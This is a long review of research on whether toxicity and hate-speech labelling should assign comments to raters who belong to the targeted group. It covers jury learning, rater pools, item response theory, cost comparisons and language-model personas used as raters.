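His alternative is to build new institutions. In Flint, Michigan, state officials insisted that contaminated tap water was safe. Residents worked with scientists who had laboratories, gave sample kits to their neighbours and proved the official report fraudulent. The emergency manager who oversaw the switch to river water was African American, like many of the people it poisoned, but this shared identity had not helped them. The equivalent in labelling would be to give an organised community some control over how harm is defined, and access to the finished labels so that it could challenge them. A few community members labelling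 comments individually have neither that control nor that access.

### Whose categories, and how many

Somebody decides which identities will count before any rater declares one. *ModelCitizens* (2025), a collection of 40,000 ratings of posts about minority groups, began with a dataset covering 13 groups and kept eight. The researchers chose groups that were likely to face online hate in North America and had enough members on Prolific, a crowdsourcing platform. Groups with few members there got no in-group raters. The final list separates "Latino" and "Mexican", although most people of Mexican descent in the United States could tick both.

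Phillips describes an older case of the same problem, from the anthropologist Gerd Baumann's study of Southall, a district of London. Local politicians divided its people into Sikhs, Hindus, Muslims, African Caribbeans and whites. But many older residents identified more with a region such as Punjab or Gujarat, or with a particular Caribbean island, and some younger ones were forming an "Asian" identity that cut across the religious divisions. Baumann thought the scheme seriously misleading, but he did not dismiss it, because people had begun to use it to describe themselves.

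Another defence of crude categories, in the case of hate speech, is that attackers use them too. Someone who rants about "Mexicans" may not care whether the target's family came from Mexico or Honduras. Even a category that nobody would use to describe themselves can still identify the people who hear the insult as meant for them, provided that the platform bases its categories on how attackers group people rather than on a census form.

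Recruiters also have to decide what to do when a person doesn't fit a category. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023) recruited raters by age and ethnicity, compared those criteria with the raters' answers to a short survey, and replaced anyone whose answers did not match. That is sensible quality control if the mismatch comes from carelessness or a false profile. But someone of mixed background might honestly give different answers on different days, and the check would remove them too.

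People with several identities are the hardest to place in a single category. Orlikowski and colleagues take the idea of intersectionality from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw. It holds that identities interact to produce experiences that none of them captures alone. For example, an insult aimed at Black women may rely on a stereotype that applies to neither Black men nor White women. The one-pool rule that Goyal and colleagues used does not account for such combinations.

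Weidinger and colleagues matched raters by race and gender together. They used four racial labels, three gender labels and the eight combinations of race with "male" or "female", but no combination of race with "non-binary". Even so, they could not recruit as many non-binary people, Asian men or Hispanic men as they wanted. About six of their 313 participants (1.9%) were non-binary. They left out sexual orientation, religion, disability and age because longer combinations would have put too much strain on the people writing the attacks.

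Four racial categories, three genders, three sexual orientations, six religions and a yes-or-no question about disability make 432 combinations. The whole study has fewer people than that, so it can't include someone from every combination. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026), which compares language models' judgements with those of demographic groups, is also limited in this way. It never combines more than two attributes, because there is less data for more specific profiles.

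Letting people describe themselves and select as many identities as they like solves part of this problem. A Black lesbian could then receive comments about Black people, about lesbians and about both, without having to choose one pool. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, raters who belonged to several communities chose which slur they wanted to judge. But some posts also involve more than one group. Of the study's 300 posts, 25 contained more than one of the three slurs, and one rater was uncomfortable judging posts that mentioned groups other than their own. Broad categories can also misplace people. A trans interviewee counted as an in-group rater for the slur assigned to the LGBTQ community, but regarded it as belonging mainly to gay men who are not trans and did not consider it theirs to reclaim.

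Self-description also doesn't settle which identity matters for a given comment. Arzberger and colleagues let their raters attach any number of identities to a passage and add new ones. One woman tagged the job advertisement with her gender and the skincare advertisement with her ethnicity. Another complained that the skincare text excluded people on low incomes, but filed the remark under "Gender (Female)". A platform that routes by declared identity has to guess which of a rater's identities will affect their response to a text, and raters sometimes find that hard to say even afterwards.

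### What it may do to the raters

Telling people why they were chosen could change their answers. Phillips recounts an experiment from Hyde's review in which two mixed-gender groups took the same maths test. Men did better than women in the group told beforehand that the test was thought to have a gender bias, but there was no significant difference in the group told it was gender-neutral. Labelling is very different from a maths test, but a rater who has just read that gay people are best placed to recognise homophobia may also feel some pressure to find it. Any such pressure would widen the gap between in-group and out-group labels, and supporters of routing might then cite that gap as proof that in-group raters see more.

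The wording of the question can add to the pressure. *ModelCitizens* asked raters whether a post would be toxic to the target group, which requires an in-group rater to speak for millions of other people. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* asked raters whether they personally would want a moderation system to report the post.

Few researchers have asked raters what routing is like for them. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), a study of misogynistic tweets, interviewed crowd workers for about 45 minutes each as they shared their screens and talked through their decisions. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* includes seven interviews, and Arzberger and colleagues' study includes five. Neither of the last two studies compares raters chosen for their identity with raters chosen without regard to it, so their interviews can suggest what routing might feel like but cannot isolate its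 effect.

Some of Arzberger and colleagues' raters welcomed the invitation to draw on their own lives. A Black woman said it was not difficult, because she had been experiencing such things since childhood. Another rater called the job advertisement "very fair" and then, on reflection, noticed that its demand for native English speakers would shut out fluent bilinguals. Others found the task painful or awkward. A man of White and Black Caribbean descent became emotional when he thought back to his childhood, and a White woman felt guilty about her advantages. A few wrote almost nothing, including one man whose whole explanation was "Women". The researchers read such answers as a refusal to invest more effort or emotion, though raters in a hurry could have written the same thing. The session paid £9 an hour and took 32 minutes on average, which comes to about £4.80.

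Tokenism is a further risk when a project has only one or two members of a group. Those people then have to represent the whole group, and the project can advertise its diversity whether or not anyone acts on what they say. Díaz and colleagues point to the term "predatory inclusion", which writers in other fields use for including people in ways that exploit them. Táíwò doubts that suffering teaches much, and thinks it unfair to ask traumatised people to carry alone a burden that everyone should share. A platform can reduce that burden by asking in-group raters only for their own opinions, and by keeping the labels of those who disagree with the rest of their group.

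## The case for mixed panels and for selecting by experience

Some researchers accept that the targeted group's judgement matters but don't think identity should decide who may label an item. They would let any qualified rater judge the comment about gay couples and the library, record who the raters are, and store gay raters' labels separately from other raters' labels so that users of the data can compare them. Employers could then hire raters using neutral criteria, which are also easier to defend in law.

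*COBRA Frames* (2023), a dataset about offensive statements and their context, followed roughly this approach. Of the 300 candidates who took its qualification test, 109 passed, and the questions about identity were optional. The paper reports that the pool consisted of 61 men, 46 women and two non-binary people, that 64 were liberal and 21 conservative, and that 40 identified as part of a minority. Users of the dataset can therefore allow for the liberal majority. But two people are too few to show how non-binary raters read a comment, and a test that ignores identity will not bring in more of them.

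A mixed panel avoids this problem by reserving places for each group. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap's team collected six ratings of each post, two from White conservatives, two from White liberals and two from Black raters, so researchers can compare the groups on every post. But reserving places is a mild form of routing, so only open recruitment with later reporting fully meets the principle that supporters of this view start from.

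### Jury learning

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, move the choice of group from the hiring of raters to the counting of their votes. They used labels from *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), for which Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people. The method has four steps:

1. Collect several ratings of each comment and record who gave them. The dataset has 107,620 comments with five ratings each, from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic).
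2. Train a model to predict how each individual rater would score a new comment. It works like a film recommendation system, and learns from the text, the rater's groups and the rater's own earlier scores.
3. Decide who sits on a jury of twelve, for example six women and six men, with three Black jurors among each.
4. Draw raters who fit that description, predict their scores and average them. The system repeats this with 100 different draws and takes the median result, which counts as toxic if it is 1 or more.

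The jurors' votes are predicted, so no juror reads the new comment. The jury's composition can also depend on the comment's topic. In one example, six seats stay the same and the other six go to women if a tweet mentions #metoo, or to Black jurors if it mentions #blm. This matches jurors to comments by identity without turning anyone away from paid work or making anyone read another insult.

Suppose the model predicts an average score of 1.7 from gay jurors for the library comment and 0.6 from everyone else. With four gay jurors out of twelve, the jury's average is 0.97 and the comment stays up. With five, it is 1.06 and the comment counts as toxic. The software can search for such tipping points, so anyone who disputes a decision can see how much it depended on the jury's makeup.

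Gordon and colleagues tested the predictions on comments that were not used in training. An ordinary classifier, which gives one score per comment, missed individual raters' scores by 0.90 points on average, compared with 0.61 for the jury model. The error fell most for Black raters, from 1.12 to 0.65. But a version of the model given only the raters' groups had an error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from information about individuals. Orlikowski's team points out in *Beyond Demographics* (2025) that nobody compared jury learning with a model given only the raters' identification numbers. Demographic details may therefore add little to a model trained on a person's previous labels.

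The team also asked 18 volunteer moderators from Discord and Reddit to choose the makeup of juries for an imaginary platform. The 16 usable juries had, proportionally, 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the original rater pool. The juries reversed an average of 13.6% of the ordinary classifier's decisions, mainly on comments the raters had disagreed about. Whether a reversal is an improvement depends on whether one agrees with the moderator's choice of jury.

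Whoever makes that choice has a lot of power. Gordon and colleagues concede that someone could use the system to shut a group out, or blame the jury for an unpopular decision, and they want platforms to publish each jury's composition. The method also can't include people on a jury if they never labelled anything. Its interface blocks groups with too few raters, and even in this unusually large dataset the test portion included only 54 conservative Hispanic men.

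### Predicting from identity and from survey answers

In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) use two models instead of having a person compose the jury. One identifies the group a comment targets. The other predicts a rater's score from the comment and a short description of the rater. Together they estimate how members of the targeted group would rate the comment. If the estimate differs from the majority's view, the platform can send the comment to a human moderator or to people from the community.

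The description of the rater can list demographic details, such as race, religion and LGBT status. It can also give answers to a survey about life online: which kinds of sites the person uses, whether they have seen toxic comments or been the target of one, and whether they think such comments are a problem. Fleisig and colleagues tried both on the data that Kumar's team had collected, with these results on the scale from 0 to 4:

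| What the model knows about the rater | Average error |
|---|---|
| Nothing, only the comment | 0.88 |
| Demographic details | 0.79 |
| Survey answers | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.69 |

The survey answers were as useful as the demographic details, and the two together did better than either alone, so they must carry partly different information. A model given only a rater's race, use of social media and opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem also had an error of 0.79. A platform might therefore predict ratings just as well without asking about sexual orientation. Leaving out that question matters most for raters who would be in danger if their answer leaked.

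But a question that predicts someone's ratings may be a poor way to choose raters. The most informative single question was whether the rater thought toxic comments were a problem. People who think so will probably flag more comments, so a platform that chose raters by their answer would decide in advance how strict its labels would be.

The full system reduced the error in predicting the targeted group's average rating from 0.76 to 0.59. Its weak point is identifying which groups a comment targets. In 100 comments that the researchers checked by hand, it identified exactly the right groups in 58% and at least some of them in 81%. Fleisig and colleagues say that such predictions are no substitute for recruiting minority raters, and suggest using them to find comments on which a community should have more say.

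### Testing knowledge and asking about experience

The survey by Kumar and colleagues gives some support for choosing raters by experience. People who had personally experienced harassment were more likely than others to flag a random comment from Reddit, Twitter or 4chan as toxic, as were LGBTQ+ people and young adults. Experience therefore matters across groups, and screening for it could admit a straight woman who had been through a harassment campaign but exclude a gay man who had never been harassed.

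That does not make them better judges, though. In *Activating the Annotator*, screening for relevant experience made no significant difference to harm ratings, but a conversation about that experience before labelling did. So the evidence for screening by experience is no stronger than the evidence for screening by identity.

A test of knowledge comes closer to measuring what advocates of lived experience value. A project on gang-related posts could ask candidates to explain the difference between "throwing up" a sign and "throwing down" one. For the library comment, it could ask about recent campaigns against books with gay characters. A straight librarian might pass and a gay rater who avoids the news might fail, which is the right result if the project needs raters who recognise the reference. The questions need answers that someone can check, so the test can't ask whether the comment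 is hateful.

People who spread coded insults can pass even a good test, because they know the insults very well. A committed homophobe could pass a test on homophobic slang and then mark every example as harmless. The *COBRA Frames* team read candidates' written explanations as well as their scores, and a check like that would catch some of these people, but not all.

Researchers can also compare raters' labels without asking personal questions. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters who tend to agree into clusters and trains a model to predict each cluster's labels. This worked better than majority-vote labels or a separate model for every rater. But the clusters may not match any social group. If gay raters differ among themselves, the method will scatter them across several clusters, and researchers won't be able to tell what gay raters thought unless they also recorded raters'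 identities.

Another approach is to choose each item's next rater to add views that are still missing. *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2024) reports that this saves the most labelling when the pool of raters is large, but that strongly favouring rare labels can give too much weight to noise.

### What each design costs

The table shows the estimated cost of each design for 10,000 posts about a group. Duan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Cost-Effectiveness of Perspective Taking in Crowdsourcing Subjective Assessment*, paid $1.20 for 24 toxicity ratings, or 5 cents each, and the table uses that price for every out-group rating. In-group ratings usually cost more because the platform must find the raters first, so the table includes prices of 10 cents and 25 cents for them. The estimates exclude platform fees and staff time.

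In-group-only labelling takes five in-group ratings per post, and the mixed panel takes two in-group and three out-group ratings. Under the second-reading design, one in-group and two out-group raters see every post, and two more in-group raters see it if the first three disagree. The table uses a disagreement rate of 48.7%, which is a guess based on the share of training posts on which the three raters disagreed in HateXplain, a widely used hate speech dataset.

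The last column shows the chance that a majority of all the ratings collected would be "toxic" for the invented insult from earlier, which 90% of in-group raters and 30% of out-group raters would call toxic.

| Design | In-group ratings | Total ratings | Cost at 10 cents | Cost at 25 cents | Insult labelled toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-group only | 50,000 | 50,000 | $5,000 | $12,500 | 99% |
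| Mixed panel | 20,000 | 50,000 | $3,500 | $6,500 | 57% |
| Second reading | 19,740 | 39,740 | $2,974 | $5,935 | 86% |

Under these assumptions, the second-reading design is cheaper than the mixed panel and catches the insult more often. The mixed panel does badly because a simple majority vote lets its three out-group raters outvote the two in-group raters. A project that keeps the labels separate could instead treat the comment as toxic if either in-group rater says so, which would catch the insult 99% of the time. But this rule would also label as toxic 19% of comments that only one in ten in-group members objects to.

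Most of the saving depends on in-group ratings costing more than other ratings. If they also cost 5 cents, in-group-only labelling and the mixed panel would both come to $2,500, so mixing would save no money. It would still reduce the burden on in-group raters. With 100 of them available, each would read 500 posts under in-group-only labelling and about 200 under either of the other designs.

Who gives the first reading also matters. If three out-group raters gave it, and three in-group raters then read the posts on which the first three disagreed, the cost at 10 cents would be almost the same, at $2,961. However, all three out-group raters would pass the insult as harmless 34% of the time, and no member of the group would see it. If one of the first three raters is in-group, all three pass it 5% of the time. In that case, the second-reading design stays cheaper than the mixed panel unless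 the first raters disagree on more than three quarters of the posts.

Duan's team tested another way to save money, asking people to estimate what another group would think. For each of 120 comments aimed at women or men, the researchers first asked at least 50 women and 50 men whether they found it toxic. Other participants then estimated what percentage of women or men had said yes. Asking group members directly usually works better when everyone costs the same, but other people's estimates can be more accurate when group members cost more and the budget is small. On a limited budget, Duan and colleagues got the best results by collecting many cheap estimates and correcting them with a few ratings from group members.

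### When later fixes fail

Jury learning and similar methods assume that a developer can repair the labels after collecting them. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) found reason to doubt this assumption using HateXplain, a dataset in which three raters marked each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. They trained one classifier on the majority-vote labels, a second on each label's share of the votes, and a third with a separate output for each of 106 raters, then averaged the third classifier's predictions across raters.

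The first two classifiers correctly labeled about 80% of the posts on which the raters had agreed, but only 58% of those on which they had disagreed. The third did slightly better on the agreed posts (83%) and worse on the disputed ones (54.5%). Its advantage was lower average confidence when it confused hate speech with merely offensive posts: 0.50, against 0.71 for the classifier trained on majority votes.

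Muhumuza and colleagues describe this as the failure of three fixes and conclude that the problem must be fixed during labelling, with a graduated scale of harm and raters from the targeted communities. But one of the three, the classifier trained on majority votes, is the ordinary method, so they tested only two fixes. The accuracy scores also appear to treat the majority's label as correct. If so, a model that learned the minority's reading would be scored as wrong. Averaging the predicted labels of 106 raters also restores much of the majority's influence. The team could not try jury learning because HateXplain does not record who its raters were.

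For the same reason, the study can't show that the raters disagreed along group lines or that in-group raters would have helped. HateXplain's raters did, however, highlight the words that had led them to a label. Among pairs who disagreed over whether a post was hateful or only offensive, 73.1% had highlighted substantially the same words. They seem to have noticed the same thing but had different thresholds for calling it hateful, which a test of knowledge would not change.

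A weaker version of the conclusion still holds. A developer can give more weight to gay raters only if some gay raters labelled the data and the records identify them. A project that wants to use jury learning later therefore has to recruit enough people from each group at the start, which again means reserving places for them.

### Language models as in-group raters

Having a language model play the in-group rater would be much cheaper. Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*, told two small models of the time, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, to judge statements about six groups while posing as a member of the group or as an outsider. For statements about Muslims, for example, the personas were a Muslim and a Catholic. For each of the six groups, Gemini's judgments with a one-line persona matched the reference labels more closely when it posed as a member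 than as an outsider.

That result is weaker than it looks. The reference labels came from ordinary crowd workers, not from members of the six groups, so the study shows that the in-group persona better matched a general crowd. Gemini did even better with no persona. For statements about LGBTQ people, it scored 0.669 without a persona, 0.639 as an LGBTQ rater and 0.574 as a straight one, on a measure where 1 is perfect. The order was the same for the other five groups, although the paper's text says the prompt without a persona typically falls between the two personas. Longer personas written with material from Wikipedia raised most of Gemini's scores, but with these the White persona scored higher than the Black one on statements about Black people.

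*LLM-as-a-Demographic*, from September 2026, tested 23 models with openly available weights against a better yardstick, the ratings of real people from each group. Without a persona, the models came closest to the judgements of White and college-educated raters. Telling the instruction-tuned models, the kind people usually chat with, to judge as a Black person moved their offensiveness ratings further from those of Black raters. Black raters did score comments higher than the overall average, by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the persona raised the models' scores by 0.080. Women rated almost exactly at the average, yet a female persona raised the scores by 0.039. The test covered Reddit comments in general, so it does not show how the models would do on comments about the group they were imitating.

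Models do better when asked about a group as a whole. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models what percentage of women would find a comment toxic, and compared the answers with ratings Duan's team had collected from at least 50 women per comment. A single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings. One person's rating is a noisy estimate of the group's view, whereas the model gives nearly the same answer each time.

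Three to five ratings give only a rough estimate, however. If 60% of women would call a comment toxic, the share in a random sample of that size will typically be off by 22 to 28 percentage points. Many labelling projects collect no more than that, so the comparison is fair, but it doesn't make the model a precise guide to women's views. Amin and colleagues also found that the models did worse on less common groups and on narrower ones. Human estimators beat most of the models at predicting how men's and non-binary people's reactions to a comment would differ. The researchers accept that some decisions need the participation of the people affected, however accurate the estimate, which the argument from authority also requires.

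A compromise is to let a model label everything and use human ratings to correct it. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) tested this in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*. When they told GPT-5.2 to answer as people of different ages, it missed the age groups' average offensiveness ratings by more than 19 percentage points. Correcting the model with ratings from randomly chosen people cut the error to 3.9 points. They then collected more of the human ratings from the groups that the model predicted worst. The error for people over 50 fell slightly, from 5.6 points to 5.2, but the average error across all age groups rose to 6.0.

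## Whether raters from the targeted group label differently

Most of the case for identity routing depends on in-group raters labeling differently from everyone else. Goyal and colleagues tested this with three rater pools and 25,500 news comments from Civil Comments, a public collection of about two million. A third of the sampled comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people and a third mentioned neither. To limit raters' exposure to abuse, the researchers drew only 30% of the sample from comments that Perspective scored above 0.6.

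The African American pool, the LGBTQ pool and a control pool of people who identified as neither each gave every comment five ratings, for 382,500 ratings in all. Raters judged toxicity and whether a comment contained an identity attack, an insult, profanity or a threat. Excluding both groups from the control pool makes the comparison cleaner, but it also makes that pool less like an ordinary crowd, which would include some African American and LGBTQ raters.

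### Small differences on average

The researchers used a regression to estimate how belonging to a pool changes the odds of a more severe answer. They published the control pool's odds relative to the other two pools. The table shows the inverse, so a number above 1 means the in-group pool was more likely than the control pool to see the problem.

| Question | LGBTQ pool | African American pool |
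|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 1.04 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Identity attack | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| Insult | 1.08 | 0.94 |
| Profanity | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Threat | 1.22 | 1.40 |

The LGBTQ pool was slightly stricter than the control pool on all five questions. The African American pool was stricter on only some questions. It saw more identity attacks and threats, but it was slightly less likely to see an insult and was not measurably stricter about toxicity, the main question.

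Most of these differences are tiny. If the control pool called 20% of comments toxic, odds 1.04 times as high would mean the LGBTQ pool called just under 21% toxic. With 127,500 ratings per pool, even a gap that small is statistically significant. The largest ratio, 1.40, is for threats, which both pools saw in very few comments. For every 100 threats the control pool marked, the African American pool would have marked about 140.

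These averages may understate how much raters differ on comments about their own group. The regression appears to cover all 25,500 comments, so two thirds of what the African American pool rated was about LGBTQ people or about neither group. The confidence intervals are also probably too narrow, because one person's ratings tend to resemble each other and the reported model has too few terms to account for each rater's habits.

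### How much of the gap is chance

Large differences can cancel out in an average, so Goyal and colleagues also compared the pools comment by comment. On toxicity, the African American pool's average rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point for 12.4% of comments, and the LGBTQ pool's did for 12.5%. The share was 8.5% for insults, about 6% for identity attacks and under 1% for threats and profanity.

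One point is a lot on a scale from −2 to 1, but with only five raters a side, two panels from the same population will sometimes differ by that much by chance, so 12% isn't necessarily the share of comments on which identity changes the answer. Suppose half of a population would call a comment toxic (−1) and the other half not toxic (1). Two panels of five differ by a point or more whenever one has at least three more "toxic" votes than the other, which happens 11% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other comments.

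| How the whole population would answer | Chance that two panels of five differ by a point or more |
|---|---|
| 10% toxic, 90% not toxic | 1% |
| 30% toxic, 70% not toxic | 8% |
| 50% toxic, 50% not toxic | 11% |
| 25% very toxic, 25% toxic, 50% not toxic | 28% |

None of these figures depends on the raters' identity. If three comments in ten were like those in the last row and the rest like those in the first, about 9% of comments would show a gap by chance alone. That mix is a guess, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. Still, chance could account for a large part of the 12%.

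Researchers could estimate how much of the 12% identity explains by recruiting a second control pool and comparing it with the first. If the two control pools were a point apart on 10% of comments, identity would explain very little of the 12%, and if they were a point apart on 2%, it would explain most of it. Goyal and colleagues report no such baseline, but they published every individual rating, which lets other researchers build a substitute. Those researchers could pool the ten ratings that the LGBTQ and control raters gave each comment, split them at random into two sets of five, and count how often the sets are a point apart.

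Without that baseline, two of the paper's other findings are hard to interpret. Similar numbers of gaps ran in each direction, which would happen if each pool noticed things the other missed, but chance would produce the same pattern. Comments with a large gap also mentioned identity more often (71%) than comments on which the two pools had exactly the same average (about 49%). Goyal and colleagues take this as support for using specialised rater pools on comments about identity. However, they had chosen two thirds of the comments because they mentioned one of the groups, so 71% is only slightly more than a random selection of those comments would contain. Two averages are also most likely to match exactly when all ten raters find a comment harmless. Comments about race or sexuality are more contentious than comments about road repairs, so they would probably also divide two panels of raters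 with the same identity more often.

Where the pools differed most, amplified harm was somewhat more common than missed harm, which doesn't fit well with the idea that outsiders mainly miss harm. In 7.2% of comments, the African American and control pools' averages were at least a point apart and the control pool's was on the toxic side of zero. In 4.5%, the gap was at least as large and the African American pool's average was on the toxic side. For the LGBTQ comparison, the figures were 6.6% for the control pool and 5.3% for the LGBTQ pool. (The paper presents these as percentages of the comments with large gaps, but they must be percentages of all comments. The scale stops at 1, so when two averages are a point apart, the lower one can't be above zero.) A few strict raters in the control pool might have caused the imbalance, but chance in who rated which comment probably did not.

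Raters' disagreements over some individual comments are hard to explain by chance. One commenter remarked, with a "jus' sayin'", that a news story had failed to mention that a killer was Black and the victims white. All five African American raters called this toxic and no control rater did. Even if a population is evenly divided on a comment, all of one five-person panel and none of the other will call it toxic only once in 512 times. Another comment divided raters in the other direction: four of the five control raters but none of the LGBTQ raters objected to "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family".

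However, these examples come from the hundred comments with the largest gaps. If people were evenly divided on a fifth of the 25,500 comments, about ten would be called toxic by all five raters in one group and none in the other by chance. The differences also didn't always concern the raters' own group. One comment that all five LGBTQ raters and no control rater called toxic was a tirade against women who own cats.

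### Three classifiers from three pools

Goyal and colleagues then trained a separate classifier on each pool's labels, starting from BERT, a language model commonly used for this at the time. They measured each classifier's AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

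| Classifier | HateCheck | Civil Comments | Synthetic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on control labels | 0.746 | 0.903 | 0.973 |
| Trained on LGBTQ labels | 0.792 | 0.869 | 0.987 |
| Trained on African American labels | 0.709 | 0.914 | 0.972 |
| Perspective | 0.664 | 0.974 | 0.994 |

The classifier trained on labels from LGBTQ raters did best of the three on HateCheck, a collection of short statements written to expose weaknesses in hate speech classifiers, and worst on news comments. The one trained on labels from African American raters did the reverse. If in-group labels were better in general, both classifiers should have beaten the control, at least on HateCheck, which concentrates on hate against particular groups.

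Goyal and colleagues write in their conclusion that models trained on a small amount of data from specialised pools can beat models trained on much more data from ordinary raters. Their specialised-pool classifiers did beat Perspective on HateCheck, but so did the control classifier, so in-group labels can't be the main reason. They also report only one classifier per pool. Training the same network twice usually gives slightly different results, which could easily explain the gap of 0.011 between the African American and control classifiers on Civil Comments. This variation is less likely to explain the larger gaps on HateCheck, but a few repeated runs would have shown whether it does.

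The researchers also tested for false alarms by checking how well each classifier ranked toxic comments without a particular identity word above harmless comments containing it. Compared with the control classifier, the LGBTQ classifier did better on "queer", "homosexual" and "muslim", and slightly better on "gay". The African American classifier did better on "muslim" but worse on "gay" and "queer". Raters from one minority therefore don't necessarily correct mistakes about another, and a platform that wanted in-group labels would need a separate pool of raters for each group.

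Raters who were not selected by identity supplied the labels treated as correct in HateCheck and Civil Comments, as Goyal and colleagues acknowledge. A classifier may therefore score low on these datasets because it learned a different standard, rather than because it learned badly.

### Separating the comment from the rater

Other collections cover more than two groups. *ModelCitizens* has in-group ratings for eight, and UC Berkeley's Measuring Hate Speech corpus records dozens of possible targets. The Berkeley corpus contains about 50,000 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit and answers from about 10,000 raters in the United States. For each comment, raters answered ten questions, from how respectful it was to whether it called for killing a large number of people.

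Most comments in the corpus have only a few raters, and each rater saw a different handful of comments. A rater with high average scores may be strict or may simply have drawn nastier comments. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, dealt with this using a method from educational testing, where examiners of different strictness mark different essays. In item response theory, several hidden quantities together determine each answer. The version that the team used is

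log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = h − d − s − t

where pₖ is the probability that a rater gives answer k and pₖ₋₁ the probability of the next milder answer. The comment's hatefulness is h. The question's difficulty is d, which is high for the question about killing because only extreme comments score highly on it. The rater's threshold is s, so a rater with a high s needs a lot of persuading, and t allows for some answers being rarer than others. Fitting the model to all the answers at once gives an estimate of each quantity.

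To see whether thresholds depend on the target, Sachdeva and colleagues fitted the model separately to 19,686 ratings of comments about Black people and 7,333 ratings of comments about white people. For each rater, they then subtracted the threshold for comments about Black people from the threshold for comments about white people. A positive difference, which they call a positive lean, means the rater more readily finds hate in comments about Black people.

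Among the 4,276 raters who had seen both kinds of comment, the median lean was 0.35 for Black raters and −0.03 for white raters. These leans multiply the odds of choosing the more severe of two neighbouring answers by 1.42 and 0.97, respectively. If a typical Black rater were equally likely to choose either answer for a comment about a white person, they would choose the more severe one about 59% of the time for an equally hateful comment about a Black person. A typical white rater would choose it about 49% of the time.

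The groups overlap a great deal despite their different medians. Many Black raters leaned towards comments about white people, as did many white raters towards comments about Black people. When the researchers estimated separate thresholds within one model and tested each rater, most showed no significant lean. Some of the spread must be noise, because the corpus has at most about six of these comments per rater on average. The lean is a difference between two thresholds, so a Black rater's lean could be positive because of a low threshold for hate against Black people or a high one for hate against white people. The paper's comparison of groups suggests that both contribute, since Black raters were slightly less likely than others to find hate in comments about white people.

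Liberals, women, non-religious raters and queer raters were also more sensitive to comments about Black people than conservatives, men, Christians and straight raters were. The difference between Black and white raters was larger than the difference between liberals and conservatives, but the statistical evidence for the political difference was much stronger, partly because the corpus has far more liberals and conservatives than Black raters. A platform that recruited Black raters for their sensitivity to racism would miss many white liberals who share it.

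A third version of the model tested whether raters from eight racial groups judged comments about their own group more severely. White and Black raters clearly did. The evidence for Asian and Middle Eastern raters was weaker (p-values of about 0.02) and would not be significant after the usual correction for testing eight groups. Latinx raters showed no significant effect, despite numbering in the hundreds, and Sachdeva and colleagues take this as a sign that Latinx raters differ among themselves. Raters also decided which group each comment targeted, and they disagreed fairly often (alpha was 0.67 for race), so some of the comments counted as own-group may not have been about the rater's group.

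The wording of the question also mattered. More than 50 people rated a comment saying that women don't need to be funny because they can have sex anyway. Women found it significantly more disrespectful, insulting and humiliating than men did, but both groups largely agreed that it was not hate speech. If a project had asked only whether the comment was hate speech, assigning it to women would have changed little.

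Sachdeva and colleagues found the effect that identity routing relies on, but they do not recommend the practice. They want to avoid having minority raters label attacks on their own group, and would rather train majority raters to be equally sensitive.

### The same ratings, compared in pairs

Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2024), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, analysed the Berkeley corpus more simply and for many more groups. They used only the direct question about hate speech, which raters could answer with yes, no or unsure. For each group, they compared how in-group and out-group raters labelled the same comments about that group. They used the same ratings as Sachdeva's team, so neither paper independently confirms the other.

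The comparison gives two measures. Prevalence is the share of pairs in which the two raters disagree. Intensity is how one-sided those disagreements are, from −1 if the in-group rater always gives the milder label to +1 if always the more severe one. Suppose that in 100 pairs, the raters agree in 80, the in-group rater is more severe in 12, and the out-group rater is more severe in 8. Prevalence is then 0.20 and intensity is (12 − 8) / 20, also 0.20, though the in-group rater is more severe in only 4 more pairs than the out-group rater.

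In-group and out-group labels differed significantly for 16 of the 29 groups tested. In-group raters were more severe for ten of these groups and milder for six. Intensity was mostly between −0.25 and 0.25, so the invented example is fairly typical. The absolute value of intensity was above 0.5 for transgender people, seniors (as the corpus defines them) and Mormons, though the corpus has only 60 Mormon raters. The transgender case also involved a lot of disagreement.

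Giorgi and colleagues call these differences biases, but they stress that nobody knows the correct labels. In-group raters who they say "overestimate" hate may be identifying it correctly. The significance test also treats every label as independent, although raters gave about 17 labels each on average, so the evidence for some of the 16 differences may be weaker than it looks.

Giorgi and colleagues found significant differences in labels for 46% of all 1,950 combinations of a rater characteristic and a target, whether or not the two were related. That is not much below the 55% for in-group raters. The two shares are not strictly comparable, because the researchers used different significance thresholds, but they suggest that sharing the target's identity is only one of many rater characteristics that go with different labels. Teenagers and young adults, for example, generally saw less hate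 than older raters, whatever the target, and the researchers suggest that younger people are more used to the tone of social media. If a pool of gay raters is younger than the general pool, the age difference could hide an effect of sexual orientation.

*Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (Ostrowicki and Plisiecki, 2026) examines which words go with high hate scores for different raters in the Berkeley corpus. It uses the Supervised Semantic Differential, which represents each comment's meaning as a list of numbers and finds the direction in which hate scores rise. Ostrowicki and Plisiecki extended the method to test whether that direction depends on the rater's race, and applied it to 44,813 ratings of comments about people of colour.

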